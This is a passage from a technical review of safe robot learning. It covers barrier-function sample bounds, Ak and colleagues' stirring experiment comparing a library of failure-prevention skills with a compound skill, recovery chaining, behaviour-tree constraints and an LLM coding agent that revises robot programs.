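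With 1,000 pairs, a lag of 4 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 5 × 10,000 × 6.91, or about 345,000 samples. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.001 instead, the bound rises to about 34.5 million. The last step of the published proof mistakenly replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n with log(n + 1), which is slightly smaller. A sharper bound in the appendix avoids that step and gives at most about 294,000 samples in the first example, so 345,000 is still a valid upper limit.

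Rare failures add far more to the number of samples than to the damage. The robot never repeats a pair it has marked, so each pair causes damage at most once. With 1,000 pairs, training can cause at most 1,000 failures, even if the search takes 34.5 million samples.

Castellano and colleagues compare their bound with the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy for the task, which is of the order of

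|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

times a logarithm. ε is the amount of total discounted reward by which the policy may fall short of the best one. If γ = 0.99 and each step earns at most 1, the total is at most 100. A shortfall of up to 1 then requires about a billion samples for 1,000 pairs, leaving out the logarithm. On the same basis the barrier requires 50,000 samples when ρ = 0.1 and 5 million when ρ = 0.001.

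The advantage depends heavily on these choices. The two figures are equal when ρ is about five in a million. If the designer accepts a shortfall of 10 instead of 1, the figures are equal at about one in 2,000, and for anything rarer the barrier takes longer to learn than the task. A very rare event hardly affects the average, so a policy can be near-optimal without accounting for it, but the robot must find every such event to finish learning the barrier.

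Both figures are worst-case upper bounds, and the comparison leaves out constants, so neither can be used to predict how long a particular robot will train. Suppose a designer divides the stirring task into 50 by 50 spoon positions, 20 points in the cycle and 8 directions of movement. This gives 400,000 state-action pairs, and with a lag of 4 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 258 million samples. Ak and colleagues trained one skill in far fewer steps, 750,000, because a neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar states, while the barrier algorithm checks each pair separately.

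The proof also assumes the learner can sample any pair. A simulator can start with the bowl half tipped over as often as necessary, but a physical robot first has to get the bowl into that position and may rarely manage it.

Once the robot has learned the barrier, it still has to learn the stirring task, but it has fewer actions to search. If the barrier rules out 30 percent of the pairs, the billion samples in the example fall to about 700 million, which saves far more than the 5 million used to learn the barrier. If it rules out only 0.1 percent, the saving is 1 million, and the robot would have finished sooner without the barrier.

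### The cost of learning both together

These savings matter less if a robot can learn safety and the task together with little extra training. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that this is possible in one important case. Their learner faces a constrained Markov decision process with H steps per run and a limit on the average cost of a run, and it cannot choose its states freely.

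If the final policy may exceed the limit by a small amount ε, the learner needs on the order of |S||A|H³/ε² runs, which matches the known minimum for learning the task with no safety limit. If the final policy must stay within the limit, the figure becomes |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is how far below the limit the safest possible policy stays on average. For example, with runs of 100 steps, a limit of two lost balls and a safest policy that loses one on average, ζ is 1 and the strict version takes 10,000 times as many runs. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, had already found the same difference between the two versions for a learner that can sample any state-action pair, and proved that the strict version is inherently harder.

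The barrier is meant for a limit of zero damage. No policy can do less than zero damage, so ζ is 0 and the strict bound becomes infinite, while the barrier's bound stays finite as long as ρ is above zero. The two sets of proofs therefore don't conflict. They give no reason to learn safety separately when a small excess over an average limit is acceptable, but when damage must never happen again after training, the barrier has a guarantee that the joint method lacks.

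Ak and colleagues made the more specific claim that training on *many* safety objectives at once makes learning harder. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020) gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed that grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so going from 10 constraints to 100 adds no more than going from 1 to 10. The upper bound in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) grows in direct proportion, so it is ten times as large for ten constraints as for one. Because these are upper bounds, neither shows that more constraints must require more samples. The barrier's bound has no term for the number of failure modes, since a single damage signal can cover spilling, sliding and tipping.

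None of this refutes Ak and colleagues, because the proofs concern tables with a separate entry for each state. A neural network may still have trouble balancing four rewards for reasons unrelated to the number of samples a table would need.

### A simulated robot that learns its barrier first

Castellano and colleagues tested the barrier on a simulated robot that moves at constant speed around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot chooses a new heading every half second, and touching the obstacle or a wall counts as damage. They divided the robot's position, heading and choice of new heading into a grid of 28,224 state-action pairs.

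The robot first learned the barrier over two million episodes. Each began at a random place and ended after 100 steps or at the first collision. The robot picked actions at random from those it had not yet marked as unsafe. It then used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, to learn to drive from one corner to a goal on the other side of the obstacle. During this stage it chose only among unmarked actions. A second robot learned the same task by Q-learning without a barrier and lost 100 points for each collision.

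The robot with the barrier reached the goal in all 100 test runs. The other robot reached it in 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes of task training, and in 49 again after 50,000. In runs where both reached the goal, the robot with the barrier usually took fewer steps, even though it kept further away from the obstacle. It probably kept this extra distance partly because of the grid. Each square is about a quarter of a metre across, and a collision from one point in a square rules out the same action from every other point in that square.

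The barrier therefore reduced the number of steps to task competence, counted from the start of task training, but not the total including safety training, because learning the barrier took 40 times as many episodes as the longer period of task training. The robot could reuse the barrier for other goals in the same room. If the barrier saved 20,000 episodes per goal, it would take 100 goals to make up for the episodes used to learn it.

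Failures during training are harder to compare. If the robot never repeats a marked action, it can collide at most 28,224 times while learning the barrier. Ordinary Q-learning has no such limit because it keeps choosing random actions a tenth of the time. But a physical robot would be unlikely to survive even a small fraction of that many collisions.

### Adding failure modes one at a time

The 2021 paper uses one damage signal throughout, while the designers of a kitchen robot may discover spilling one month and sliding the next. The definition of the barrier implies that any pair marked unsafe for spilling stays unsafe when sliding is added, because a policy that avoids both failures also avoids spilling. The robot therefore never has to remove an old unsafe mark. However, a state can be safe for each failure alone and unsafe for both together.

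Suppose the robot's spoon is deep in thick batter in a nearly full bowl. The robot can only lift the spoon, which spills batter, or push it onward, which makes the bowl slide. Nothing else can go wrong afterwards.

| | Spilling only | Sliding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the spoon | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| Push the spoon onward | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Best action available | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| Plunge the spoon in (leads to this state) | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

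Plunging the spoon in is safe on both separate lists, because a robot that only has to avoid spilling can then push, and one that only has to avoid sliding can lift. A robot that merges the lists will still plunge the spoon in, and only then find that every way out causes a failure. Two independent prevention skills would not help, since one would push and the other would lift. Ak and colleagues had a related problem when one of their prevention skills introduced a new failure.

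The robot can repair the merged barrier by continuing to apply the update rule. Both ways out already have a value of −∞, so the next time the robot plunges the spoon in, it marks that action as unsafe too. If it has kept a record of where its actions led, it can calculate this without another accident.

A result in *reachability analysis*, which computes the states from which a system can or cannot avoid danger, supports the same conclusion. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) splits a system into parts, analyses each part and combines the answers. When each part has its own controls, combining the states that are unsafe for each of two dangers gives exactly the states that are unsafe when both dangers are considered together. This need not hold when the parts share a control, because an action that keeps one part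 safe may not protect the other. A robot that stirs a pot with one arm and slices bread with the other could treat the two jobs separately, as long as they don't affect each other, but spilling and sliding both depend on the same spoon.

Splitting the problem can save a lot of time where it is valid. In a model of a car avoiding an obstacle, a collision requires the car to overlap the obstacle both lengthwise and sideways. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of danger can be split even though both parts share the steering. Splitting it cut the calculation from about 80 minutes to 30 seconds.

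Viability theory, which studies whether a system can stay within given limits, makes a similar distinction. The chapter *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems* considers the states from which *every* possible course of events stays within the limits. A state meets this condition for several limits at once exactly when it meets it for each limit separately. For states from which *at least one* course stays within the limits, the chapter shows only that tighter limits never add states. A robot with a fixed policy has no choices left to make, so showing separately that it never spills and that it never slides is enough to show that it avoids both. Designers can therefore check a finished policy for one failure at a time, even though they cannot always build it that way.

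The old barrier is a useful starting point when a new failure is found, but it may not save much. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, prove that when the set of dangerous states grows, a calculation that starts from the old safety map still reaches the correct new one. In their example, an object that speeds up and brakes along a line, this took 109 steps, compared with 115 from scratch. The saving was much larger when the dangerous states stayed the same but outside disturbances became stronger, with 112 steps instead of 311. When a danger was removed, starting from the old map took longer, with 169 steps instead of 110, because the map was too cautious and the calculation had to correct it.

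These steps are computations with a known model of the system, not attempts by a robot. For a robot that learns by trial, Castellano and colleagues' argument comparing two versions of their algorithm also implies that starting with correct old marks never takes more samples on average than starting with none. It does not show how many samples the old marks save.

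## The stirring experiment: one prevention skill for each failure found

The proofs cover tables, not neural networks, so it takes an experiment to find out whether a stirring robot gains from learning safety separately. Ak and colleagues ran one with the simulated stirring robot used as the example so far, comparing a library of separately trained skills with a single compound skill.

### From stopping to preventing

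In the group's earlier work, the robot reacted to danger more simply, by stopping. Ak, Inceoglu and Sariel (2019), in *When to stop for safe manipulation in unstructured environments?*, built a monitor that uses a neural network to classify whether a humanoid robot should stop, based on the current task, the failure and how the robot is interacting with its surroundings. The monitor had to be selective, because a robot that halts at every disturbance can't finish its task. In tabletop tests with a physical robot, its decisions were 98 percent accurate. How good that is depends on how often stopping was the right answer, since a robot that never stopped would also be right 98 percent of the time if only 2 situations in 100 called for a stop.

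Stopping leaves the task unfinished and may leave the danger in place, since a bowl that has slid to the edge of the table is still there after the arm halts. In the 2023 method, the robot instead acts to reduce the risk and then resumes the task.

Ak and colleagues kept this behaviour separate from the task because they expected that training the two together would give a worse policy. Menekşe, Ak and Sarıel (2024) give a more specific reason in *Çift Kollu Robotlarda Derin Deterministik Politika Gradyanı ile Hata Önleme* (failure prevention in two-armed robots). The states that earn the most task reward often lie close to unsafe ones, so a policy trained on a mixed reward tends either to neglect safety or to become too cautious. For example, a wide, fast stroke through a bowl moves the most balls but is also the most likely to throw some out.

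### Building a prevention skill

Ak and colleagues trained every skill in the experiment with *deep deterministic policy gradient*, a method that trains a critic alongside the policy network. They first trained the base skill on the stirring reward alone, then ran it and watched what went wrong.

The only failure with the fixed bowl was spilling. The free bowl also slid, and did so more often when it held more balls. As it slid, friction with the table could make it pivot and tip over, spilling most of the balls.

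For each failure mode, Ak and colleagues chose a quantity to measure and two thresholds, which they set by trial.

| Failure mode | Measured quantity | Risk switches on | Risk switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | Distance of the bowl from its starting place | 0.05 m | 0.02 m |
| Overturning | Tilt of the bowl | 0.3 rad (about 17°) | 0.1 rad (about 6°) |
| Spilling | Share of a ball outside the bowl, for the ball that sticks out most | 0.66 | 0.33 |

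The gap between the thresholds keeps the robot from switching back and forth between skills. With a single threshold at 5 centimetres, the prevention skill would push the bowl back to 4.9, the base skill would take over and drag it to 5.1, and control could switch several times a second. Under the actual rule, a bowl that has slid 5 centimetres counts as risky until it is back within 2, so a bowl at 3 centimetres is risky only if it is on its way back from 5.

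This risk estimate depends on the bowl's current position, not its speed, and includes no forecast. That is probably enough for a slide, which builds up gradually, but it can't warn of a ball that flies out between two readings.

Ak and colleagues wrote a procedure to create the risk of each failure on purpose, so that each prevention skill would get enough practice. For sliding, the simulator puts the bowl at a random spot far enough from its proper place. For overturning, the robot moves the spoon in a random direction until the bowl tilts past the threshold. For spilling, the robot moves the spoon toward a random point in the bowl until a ball rises far enough above the rim. The training episode starts only once the risk is present.

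At each step, the prevention skill then earns

reward = 1 − risk

where risk is 1 while it is on and 0 while it is off. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps, a skill that clears the risk after 20 steps and keeps it off earns about 81 of a possible 99 points. One that takes 100 steps earns about 36, so training favours quick action. Stirring earns nothing here, and neither does avoiding the other two failures. The skill also receives one input that the base skill lacks, which is the measured quantity for its own failure mode.

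### Choosing which skill moves the spoon

The library now holds the base skill and the finished prevention skills, and the robot chooses among them by a fixed rule. If no risk is on, the robot uses the base skill to move the spoon. Otherwise it uses the prevention skill for the most important risk that is on. Ak and colleagues put overturning first because it prevents the robot from completing the task, and spilling second because it spoils the result. Sliding comes last because the robot can still stir a bowl that has moved, although the bowl is harder to observe and reach.

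In one run of 1,000 steps, or about 50 seconds, the bowl starts out of place, so the robot begins by pushing it back. When the bowl starts to tip, the overturn-prevention skill takes over until the danger has passed. The slide-prevention skill then finishes moving the bowl, and the robot stirs. Later, the bowl drifts again just as a ball is about to spill. Preventing spills has higher priority, so the robot deals with the ball first, then moves the bowl back and continues stirring.

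The ranking determines which skill has control, but it cannot guarantee that a safe movement exists, because behaviours that are safe on their own can conflict. The skill in control also has no information about the other risks. For example, the skill that levels the bowl was not trained to avoid flicking out a ball.

### Results in the simulator

Ak and colleagues tested each policy in 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. The stirring score is the total distance, in metres, that the balls in the bowl moved. The table gives averages per episode, with standard deviations in brackets.

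| Bowl | Policy | Stirring score | Spills | Distance of bowl from its place | Overturns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Base skill alone | 251.29 (12.90) | 2.2 (1.32) | 0.11 m | 0 |
| Free | Library of four skills | 159.64 (34.67) | 0.20 (0.52) | 0.05 m | 0 |
| Free | Compound skill | 126.76 (10.70) | 0.15 (0.36) | 0.022 m | 0 |
| Fixed | Base skill alone | 329.00 (17.57) | 4.55 (1.50) | – | – |
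| Fixed | Base skill and spill prevention | 87.20 (53.98) | 0.10 (0.30) | – | – |

With the bowl free, the three prevention skills cut spills by 91 percent and stirring by 36 percent. The robot would still spill about 14 times in an hour of continuous stirring.

The comparison with the compound skill is much closer. The library stirred 26 percent more, while the compound skill kept the bowl nearer its place. Over all 20 episodes, the library had four spills and the compound skill had three. Relative to the amount of stirring, they spilled at almost the same rate, with 1.25 spills per 1,000 metres of ball movement for the library and 1.18 for the compound skill. Ak and colleagues describe the library as slightly better at stirring and the compound skill as slightly better at preventing failures.

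The overturning column provides little evidence about whether overturn prevention works, because even the base skill never overturned the bowl in these tests. Ak and colleagues explain that the bowl tips only when the robot pushes on the bowl itself, which only the slide-prevention skill does. This fits poorly with their earlier account, in which they discovered overturning while testing the base skill. A library with slide prevention but no overturn prevention would have been a useful comparison. Without it, the evidence that overturn prevention works comes from individual runs like the one above.

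### Why the compound skill stirred so little

Ak and colleagues traced the path of one randomly chosen ball under each policy. The library moved the spoon in circles, while the compound skill moved it back and forth along a short line, which barely changed the balls' positions. The researchers take this as a sign that combining the objectives made the skill worse.

The reward may also explain why the compound skill stirred less than the base skill. Ak and colleagues added the compound skill's four rewards without weighting them. Over 1,000 steps, a robot that keeps all three risks off earns 3,000 points for safety. If training measured ball movement in the same units as the tests, stirring earned only 127 points at the compound skill's rate and would have earned 251 at the base skill's. Leaving one risk on for an eighth of the run would cancel that 124-point gain. The base skill left the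 bowl 11 centimetres out of place on average, so its slide risk was almost certainly on for much more than an eighth of the run.

A narrow stroke is therefore a good solution to the problem the compound skill was trained to solve, and a robot that had learned perfectly might have stirred in a similar way. Giving the stirring reward ten times as much weight might have produced circles, in which case the narrow stroke reflects the choice of weights rather than a difficulty in learning.

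The library may also have had more information than the compound skill. Ak and colleagues trained the compound skill in the same way as the base skill except for the reward. If the inputs were also the same, the compound skill would have had no direct measurement of how far the bowl had slid or tilted, or of how high the balls stood. It could not have stirred hard and eased off when the bowl began to move, so its best option would have been a stroke gentle enough for every situation. It also lacked the practice in risky states that each prevention skill received. A fairer test would give the compound skill the same inputs and risky starting states as the library, and would train both several times, since reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from one run to the next.

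A master's thesis from the same university offers a partial check on whether having several safety objectives in itself makes a policy perform worse. In *Failure prevention in robot manipulation using adversarial reinforcement learning*, Kutay (2023) also used a simulated bowl with 40 balls, but trained policies only to prevent failures. One policy had to prevent every type of failure, while separate policies each had to prevent one type. Kutay measured how often they succeeded within a time window and how many steps they took to reduce the risk. The separate policies did only slightly better. This suggests that combining several kinds of prevention reduces performance only slightly, and that any trouble with Ak and colleagues' compound skill came from combining prevention with stirring.

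### From two skills to four

With the bowl fixed, the library held only the base skill and spill prevention. Adding spill prevention reduced spills over the 20 episodes from 91 to 2, but it also reduced stirring by 73 percent, twice the loss that three prevention skills caused when the bowl was free.

Part of the reason is probably that a free bowl gives way when the spoon pushes, so less force reaches the balls and fewer spill. Ak and colleagues also found that the library's stirring score depends heavily on how fast a prevention skill clears the risk, because the robot does not resume stirring until the risk is cleared. If the balls moved only while the base skill had control, and at its usual rate, the base skill would have had control for 27 percent of the time with the bowl fixed and 64 percent with it free. The real shares are probably lower, since prevention movements stir the balls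 too. The standard deviation of 54 on an average of 87 suggests that the robot hardly stirred in some episodes.

Ak and colleagues cite the expansion from two skills to four as evidence that the method adapts easily to new failures. When they freed the bowl, they trained skills to prevent sliding and overturning, and added them to the library without retraining the two already there. With the larger library, the robot stirred more than it had with the smaller one and had nearly as few spills, although more could go wrong.

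However, the comparison changes the bowl and the library at the same time. Nobody tested the two-skill library with the bowl free, so it is impossible to tell how much the new skills helped and how much the robot benefited from a bowl that gives way. That missing test would also show how badly a library does between the appearance of a new failure and the arrival of a skill to prevent it, which matters for any robot that has to keep working in the meantime.

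### A physical robot and a bowl that was too full

Ak and colleagues then moved the four-skill library to a physical Baxter. In the simulator the exact position of the bowl and every ball is available. On the real robot, a tracking program estimated the bowl's position and tilt. Following each ball was impractical, so the robot took a cloud of measured points on the contents and used the highest one:

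spill reading ≈ (height of the highest point − height of the rim) / diameter of a ball

The balls were 2 centimetres across, so a ball whose top is 1.4 centimetres above the rim gives a reading of 0.7, which switches the risk on. The robot chose a new movement every 100 milliseconds, half as often as in the simulator, so strokes of the same size were half as fast.

In short tests that began with one of the risks already present, the robot easily avoided the failure and went back to stirring. It also coped when a person moved the bowl, added balls or took some out. This test is useful because people's actions are a source of danger, along with the robot's own actions and the environment, according to AIR Lab's *Predicting and Preventing Unsafe Situations for Service Robots*, the project page for this work. Ak and colleagues describe all these results only qualitatively. They give no success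 rates, and the robot could not track the balls well enough to calculate a stirring score.

In two-minute runs with different numbers of balls, the robot stirred steadily and dealt with risks as they came until the container was about 70 percent full. Above that level, it could not easily lower the highest ball and got stuck in failure prevention. If the balls stay heaped above the rim wherever the spoon goes, the spill reading never falls below 0.33 and the base skill never regains control. The fixed-priority rule has no time limit or other way to end this state, and the library has no skill for taking out a few balls, as a person would.

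With many balls in the bowl, some also popped out suddenly, and the existing risk estimates could not predict this. Ak and colleagues suggest that force sensors might, but the robot had none.

### What the library cost to train

Each skill trained for 1,500 episodes, or 750,000 steps. Including safety training, the library took 3 million steps, four times as many as the compound skill. The library's total would be higher still if it counted the movements that create the risk before each prevention episode. Prevention training also included 4,500 episodes that began with a risk already present, which on a physical robot would mean deliberately causing thousands of near-accidents.

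The case for the library rests on what happens when somebody finds a new failure. Let B be the number of steps needed to train the base skill, P the number for one prevention skill, and C the number for a compound skill trained from scratch. Suppose the designers know of k failure modes at the start and discover m more, one at a time. The totals are

library: B + (k + m)P

compound skill: (1 + m)C

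Adding a skill takes fewer training steps than retraining whenever P is less than C. In the stirring experiment both were 750,000, so each new failure mode requires the same number of steps either way. A library that starts with three known failure modes therefore uses three more training runs than retraining does, and that difference stays the same however many failures are found later. If C is greater than P, the two totals become equal after (B + kP − C)/(C − P) discoveries. The table gives examples for k = 3. The first row uses the experiment's step counts, and the others use invented ones.

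| Base skill | Each prevention skill | Each compound skill | New failure modes until the library costs no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 | Never |
| 750,000 | 750,000 | 1,500,000 | 2 |
| 750,000 | 250,000 | 750,000 | 2 |
| 750,000 | 250,000 | 1,500,000 | 0 |

Ak and colleagues didn't know all three failure modes at the start, which favors the library. They trained the base skill, found spilling, and found the other two after they freed the bowl. Retraining a compound skill at each of these points would have taken three training runs, or 2.25 million steps, against the library's four.

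The formula assumes that retraining starts from scratch. A designer could continue training the old compound skill with the new safety reward added, which might take far fewer steps, though the network could lose some of what it had learned. The formula also assumes that a new skill causes no new failures, but in this experiment slide prevention led to overturning. If each prevention skill has a chance q of creating one further failure mode that needs its own skill, a single discovery leads to 1/(1 − q) new skills on average. The rate here was one in three, which gives an average of 1.5, but three skills are too few to estimate q with any confidence.

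Reusing prevention skills across tasks reduces the training needed. In the published version, Ak and colleagues took the overturn-prevention skill from the stirring task and added it, unchanged, to a library whose base skill was pushing. In an example run, the robot detected that the object might tip over and prevented it. If this works reliably, overturn prevention needs no new training for the second task. Slide prevention is harder to reuse because the robot pushes the bowl from the inside, which may not work on an object that isn't a container. Ak and colleagues say that a robot may have to try out old skills to find which ones help in a new situation, and they leave a broader study to future work.

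### The learning curves that would settle the matter

Ak and colleagues chose the training budget of 750,000 steps, so it doesn't show how quickly any skill was learned. Overturn prevention might have been good enough after 100,000 steps. After equal training, the base skill stirred twice as much as the compound skill. This fits the idea that a robot becomes competent at a task sooner when it learns the task alone, but the two skills were trained to do different things.

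To measure learning speed, researchers would need learning curves, which plot test scores at regular intervals during training. On their page for the published version, Ak and colleagues compare finished policies and show no curves. A useful set would track stirring, spills and sliding for every skill over several independent training runs. Training of the compound skill would continue to 3 million steps, to match the library's total. If its stirring was still improving at 750,000 steps, it was learning slowly. If the score had levelled off long before, the skill had settled on a cautious stroke and more training would not have helped. Training further compound skills with one, two and three safety rewards would show whether each additional reward delays learning, as the claim about many safety objectives requires.

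Menekşe and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing speed by giving the stirring arm the same short training in three conditions. The left arm of a simulated Baxter learned to stir a bowl of 180 balls over 100 episodes of 100 steps. The right arm stayed idle, held the bowl with a skill it had already learned, or learned to hold the bowl at the same time. The averages below come from 60 test episodes of 200 steps per condition.

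| Right arm | Stirring score | Balls spilled | Average sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.03 | 51.55 | 0.11 |
| Already trained to hold the bowl | 0.14 | 2.55 | 0.01 |
| Learning to hold the bowl | 0.10 | 38.95 | 0.21 |

The robot learned to stir best when it already had the safety skill. When both arms learned at the same time, the bowl slid more than it did with no help. Menekşe and colleagues attribute this to the added complexity of two learners with separate goals. While the right arm is still learning, the bowl's response to the same stroke keeps changing, so the left arm has to learn in changing conditions.

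This is good evidence that learning safety first can reduce the number of steps needed to learn the task. It is weaker evidence about total training, which includes the right arm's earlier practice. If that arm also trained for 10,000 steps, the best condition used twice as many steps as the one with the idle arm. Holding the bowl also makes stirring physically easier, as a clamp would, whereas Ak and colleagues' prevention skills interrupt the stirring. And 10,000 steps is less than a seventieth of the training that each of their skills received, so the differences might shrink with more practice.

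### Who finds the new failures

Ak and colleagues' claims about unlisted failures became less prominent over time. The preprint's abstract included both the remark that failures are hard to list and a claim that the method adapts easily to novel ones. The abstract published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in December 2023 contains neither. Their page for the published version still has a section on adapting to novel failures, but the new abstract emphasizes modularity, which the experiment supports better.

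People identified all the failures by watching the robot, then decided what to measure and set the thresholds. They also wrote the procedures that create the risks and ranked the failures by importance. The robot learned how to move the spoon when a risk was active. The method therefore covers an unanticipated failure only if a person notices it.

If the bowl overturns only during slide prevention, as Ak and colleagues say, then testing the base skill alone would not have revealed the problem. Each new skill can take the robot into situations it never reached before, so the designers have to test the whole library again whenever they add one. Some failures may appear only when one particular skill takes over from another, and the number of pairs to check grows from three with three prevention skills to 45 with ten.

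Later work from the group automates some of the human tasks. In *Hata Önleme Politikalarinin Çekişmeli Öǧrenilmesi* (adversarial learning of failure prevention policies), Kutay, Ak and Sariel (2023) trained opponents to cause sliding, overturning and spilling. These opponents then raised the risks while a protective policy learned to reduce them. This can replace the hand-written procedures for starting an episode in a risky state. Someone still has to define the risk, and in his thesis Kutay built each risk function by hand.

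In the doctoral thesis *A hierarchical framework for preventing robot manipulation failures*, Ak (2026) acknowledges that a skill library alone cannot handle unexpected failures. The thesis adds a second procedure, SafeIt, for use after such a failure. A human expert marks the single point in the recording of the failed run where the failure began. From this one example, the system builds a classifier that estimates risk in later runs. An "aggressor" skill learns to cause the risky states, and a prevention skill learns to get out of them. The new classifier and prevention skill then join the library, and nothing already in it needs retraining.

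Marking one moment is far less work than choosing a measurement, setting two thresholds and writing a starting procedure. But the expert still has to notice the failure, which is why Ak describes the system as semi-autonomous. The classifier also needs inputs that change before the failure happens. An expert could easily mark when a ball pops out of an overfull bowl, but the mark would not help a robot without a force sensor if only that sensor could have given warning.

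## Experiments that add skills or safety lessons in sequence

In the stirring experiment, people found each failure by watching the robot. A simulator can find some failures by running the robot's existing controllers many times and saving every state in which they fail. *Recovery Chaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) used failure states collected this way to train a recovery policy, a learned behaviour that returns the robot to a state from which it can finish the task.

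### Returning to a controller that already works

Vats and colleagues start from a sequence of hand-written controllers. In one simulated task, four controllers move the gripper above a small loaf of bread, pick it up, carry it to a second bin and put it down. The sequence works 70 percent of the time. Most failures happen when the bread lies near a wall of the bin, because the gripper hits the wall on its way down. The researchers ran the controllers from different starting positions, stopped a run whenever the force on the gripper passed a threshold, and saved the complete state of the simulator. Every practice run of the recovery policy begins in one of the 100 failures they collected.

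The recovery policy can make a small movement, such as a 2-centimetre shift or a quarter turn, or hand control to any of the existing controllers. After a handover, the remaining controllers run to the end. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it learns by trial and error which controller to return to and from where, without anyone having to describe or demonstrate a good recovery.

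Vats and colleagues compared this with two other ways to learn recovery. Standard reinforcement learning used only the small movements, so it had to finish the task by itself. The other method first used recorded runs to learn which states each controller could handle, then rewarded the policy for reaching one of those states. Each method trained for 200,000 steps, and the success rates below are averages over five training runs.

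| Task | Controllers alone | Plus standard reinforcement learning | Plus recovery to pre-learned states | Plus recovery with handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move bread between bins | 70% | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| Put a box on a shelf | 51% | 52% | 56% | 83% |
| Put a box on a cluttered shelf | 38% | 41% | 43% | 57% |

Recovery with handovers rescued about two thirds of the failed runs in the first two tasks and just under a third on the cluttered shelf. The learning curves show no progress for standard reinforcement learning in any task. It could earn its first reward only if a long series of small movements happened to complete the task, whereas a single handover can complete it. But each handover triggers many controller movements, so 200,000 steps of the handover policy probably require more simulation than 200,000 small movements. A second version of the method skips the simulation when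 a classifier predicts with high confidence that the handover will succeed, but still simulates a random 20 percent of these cases. This version learned faster in two of the three tasks.

The existing controllers never change, so the robot cannot forget what they do. It can also find new uses for them. When a box twisted in the gripper after hitting the shelf, the policy moved the box deeper inside and then started the placing controller, which straightened it by pushing it against the back wall. The designers had written that controller to start outside the shelf, with the box upright.

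This method still needs a failure signal that stops the robot before the failure becomes irreversible. It could help a robot whose spoon has hit the rim of a bowl, but not one that has already poured soup on the floor. On a physical arm, the recovery policy worked in 14 of 15 trials with a box, a mustard bottle and a can. The researchers deliberately caused the initial failures by giving the robot a wrong position for the shelf.

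### Skills that undo each other's work

Separately trained controllers can each do their own job well but cause the overall task to fail when combined. In *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a simulated warehouse robot that fetches items while a forklift drives around. The robot uses learned controllers for moving, grasping and placing. A *behaviour tree*, an ordered set of conditions, selects among them. For example, if the robot is not holding the item, the tree selects grasping.

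The movement controller was rewarded for getting closer to a goal but not for keeping hold of the item. In tests, the robot lost the item in 55 percent of runs and had to go back and grasp it again. In a simpler test, a robot got caught in a loop. One controller drove it toward a goal through an unsafe area, a safety controller drove it out, and the first controller drove it in again.

For each controller, Rietz and colleagues trained an estimator to predict which actions would eventually undo an earlier step, and blocked those actions. Like the barrier function, the estimator accounts for effects beyond the next moment. In the simpler test, it ruled out stepping onto a slope from which the robot would inevitably slide into the unsafe area. The table gives results from 1,000 warehouse runs per method.

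| Training | Success | Runs that lost the item | Runs that broke the forklift safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Constraint added after training | 44% | 0.2% | 34% |
| Penalty during training | 83% | 14% | 43% |
| Penalty during training, constraint added afterwards | 82% | 1% | 27% |
| Constraint during training | 93% | 0% | 19% |

Adding the constraint afterwards prevented almost all item losses but nearly halved the success rate. Rietz and colleagues explain that a placing controller might have learned to finish by dropping the item from too high. Once the constraint blocks that action, the controller has no other learned way to finish and runs out of time. The controllers trained with a penalty relied less on such actions, so the same constraint hardly affected them.

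Adding safety to a finished base skill carries this risk. A prevention skill like those in the stirring library may harm the base skill less because it takes control temporarily instead of blocking actions, but a base skill that depends on a risky movement will have trouble with either method.

Learning the safety constraint first also made one controller learn faster. With the constraint, the robot did not have to explore actions that released the item, so the placing controller's performance levelled off after about 13 million steps instead of 22 million. The estimator for placing used data from the grasping controller's training. The moving controller had no earlier controller to supply data, so its estimator needed 5 million extra steps, compared with 100 million for the controller itself. The robot was still not safe around the forklift, since even the best version broke that rule in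 almost a fifth of runs.

### An agent that repairs its own programs

Someone still had to write the behaviour tree and choose its conditions. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave that kind of work to a coding agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5. The agent writes a program that divides a task into stages, each of which calls a skill, also written as code, from a library. During a run, each stage records a pass, a failure or an inconclusive result, along with a cause and the evidence. The agent finds the earliest stage that went wrong and changes either the skill or how the program combines the stages.

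A revised program has to pass several tests before it replaces the old one. It first runs on three practice layouts (arrangements of the objects). If it does at least as well as the current best version, it runs on the full practice set and then on further layouts that test robustness. Finally, a supervising agent compares the old and new versions on the same test layouts. The agent that writes the revisions cannot see the records of those runs. If the two versions differ by four or fewer successes in 64 runs, both run at least twice more on the layouts where their results disagreed.

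Testing matters because plausible repairs often fail. In one task, the robot had to put a tape measure, a hammer, a wrench and pliers into matching slots. Better grasp points and a check after each placement raised success from 20 to 33 of 40 practice layouts. The agent then changed how the robot lowered the pliers, and success fell to 26. Another adjustment raised it only to 27. Sun and colleagues report that development went back to the version with 33 successes. The agent then had the robot press down the raised side of tape measures that leaned against the rim of their slot, and success reached 38.

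Across ten simulated tasks, only 150 of the 317 revisions with comparable tests raised the success rate. Average success on the practice layouts rose from 30.0 percent for the first programs to 86.2 percent for the final ones. The final programs averaged 83.6 percent on the robustness and test layouts, but those results were also used to select them, so this figure may be somewhat too high.

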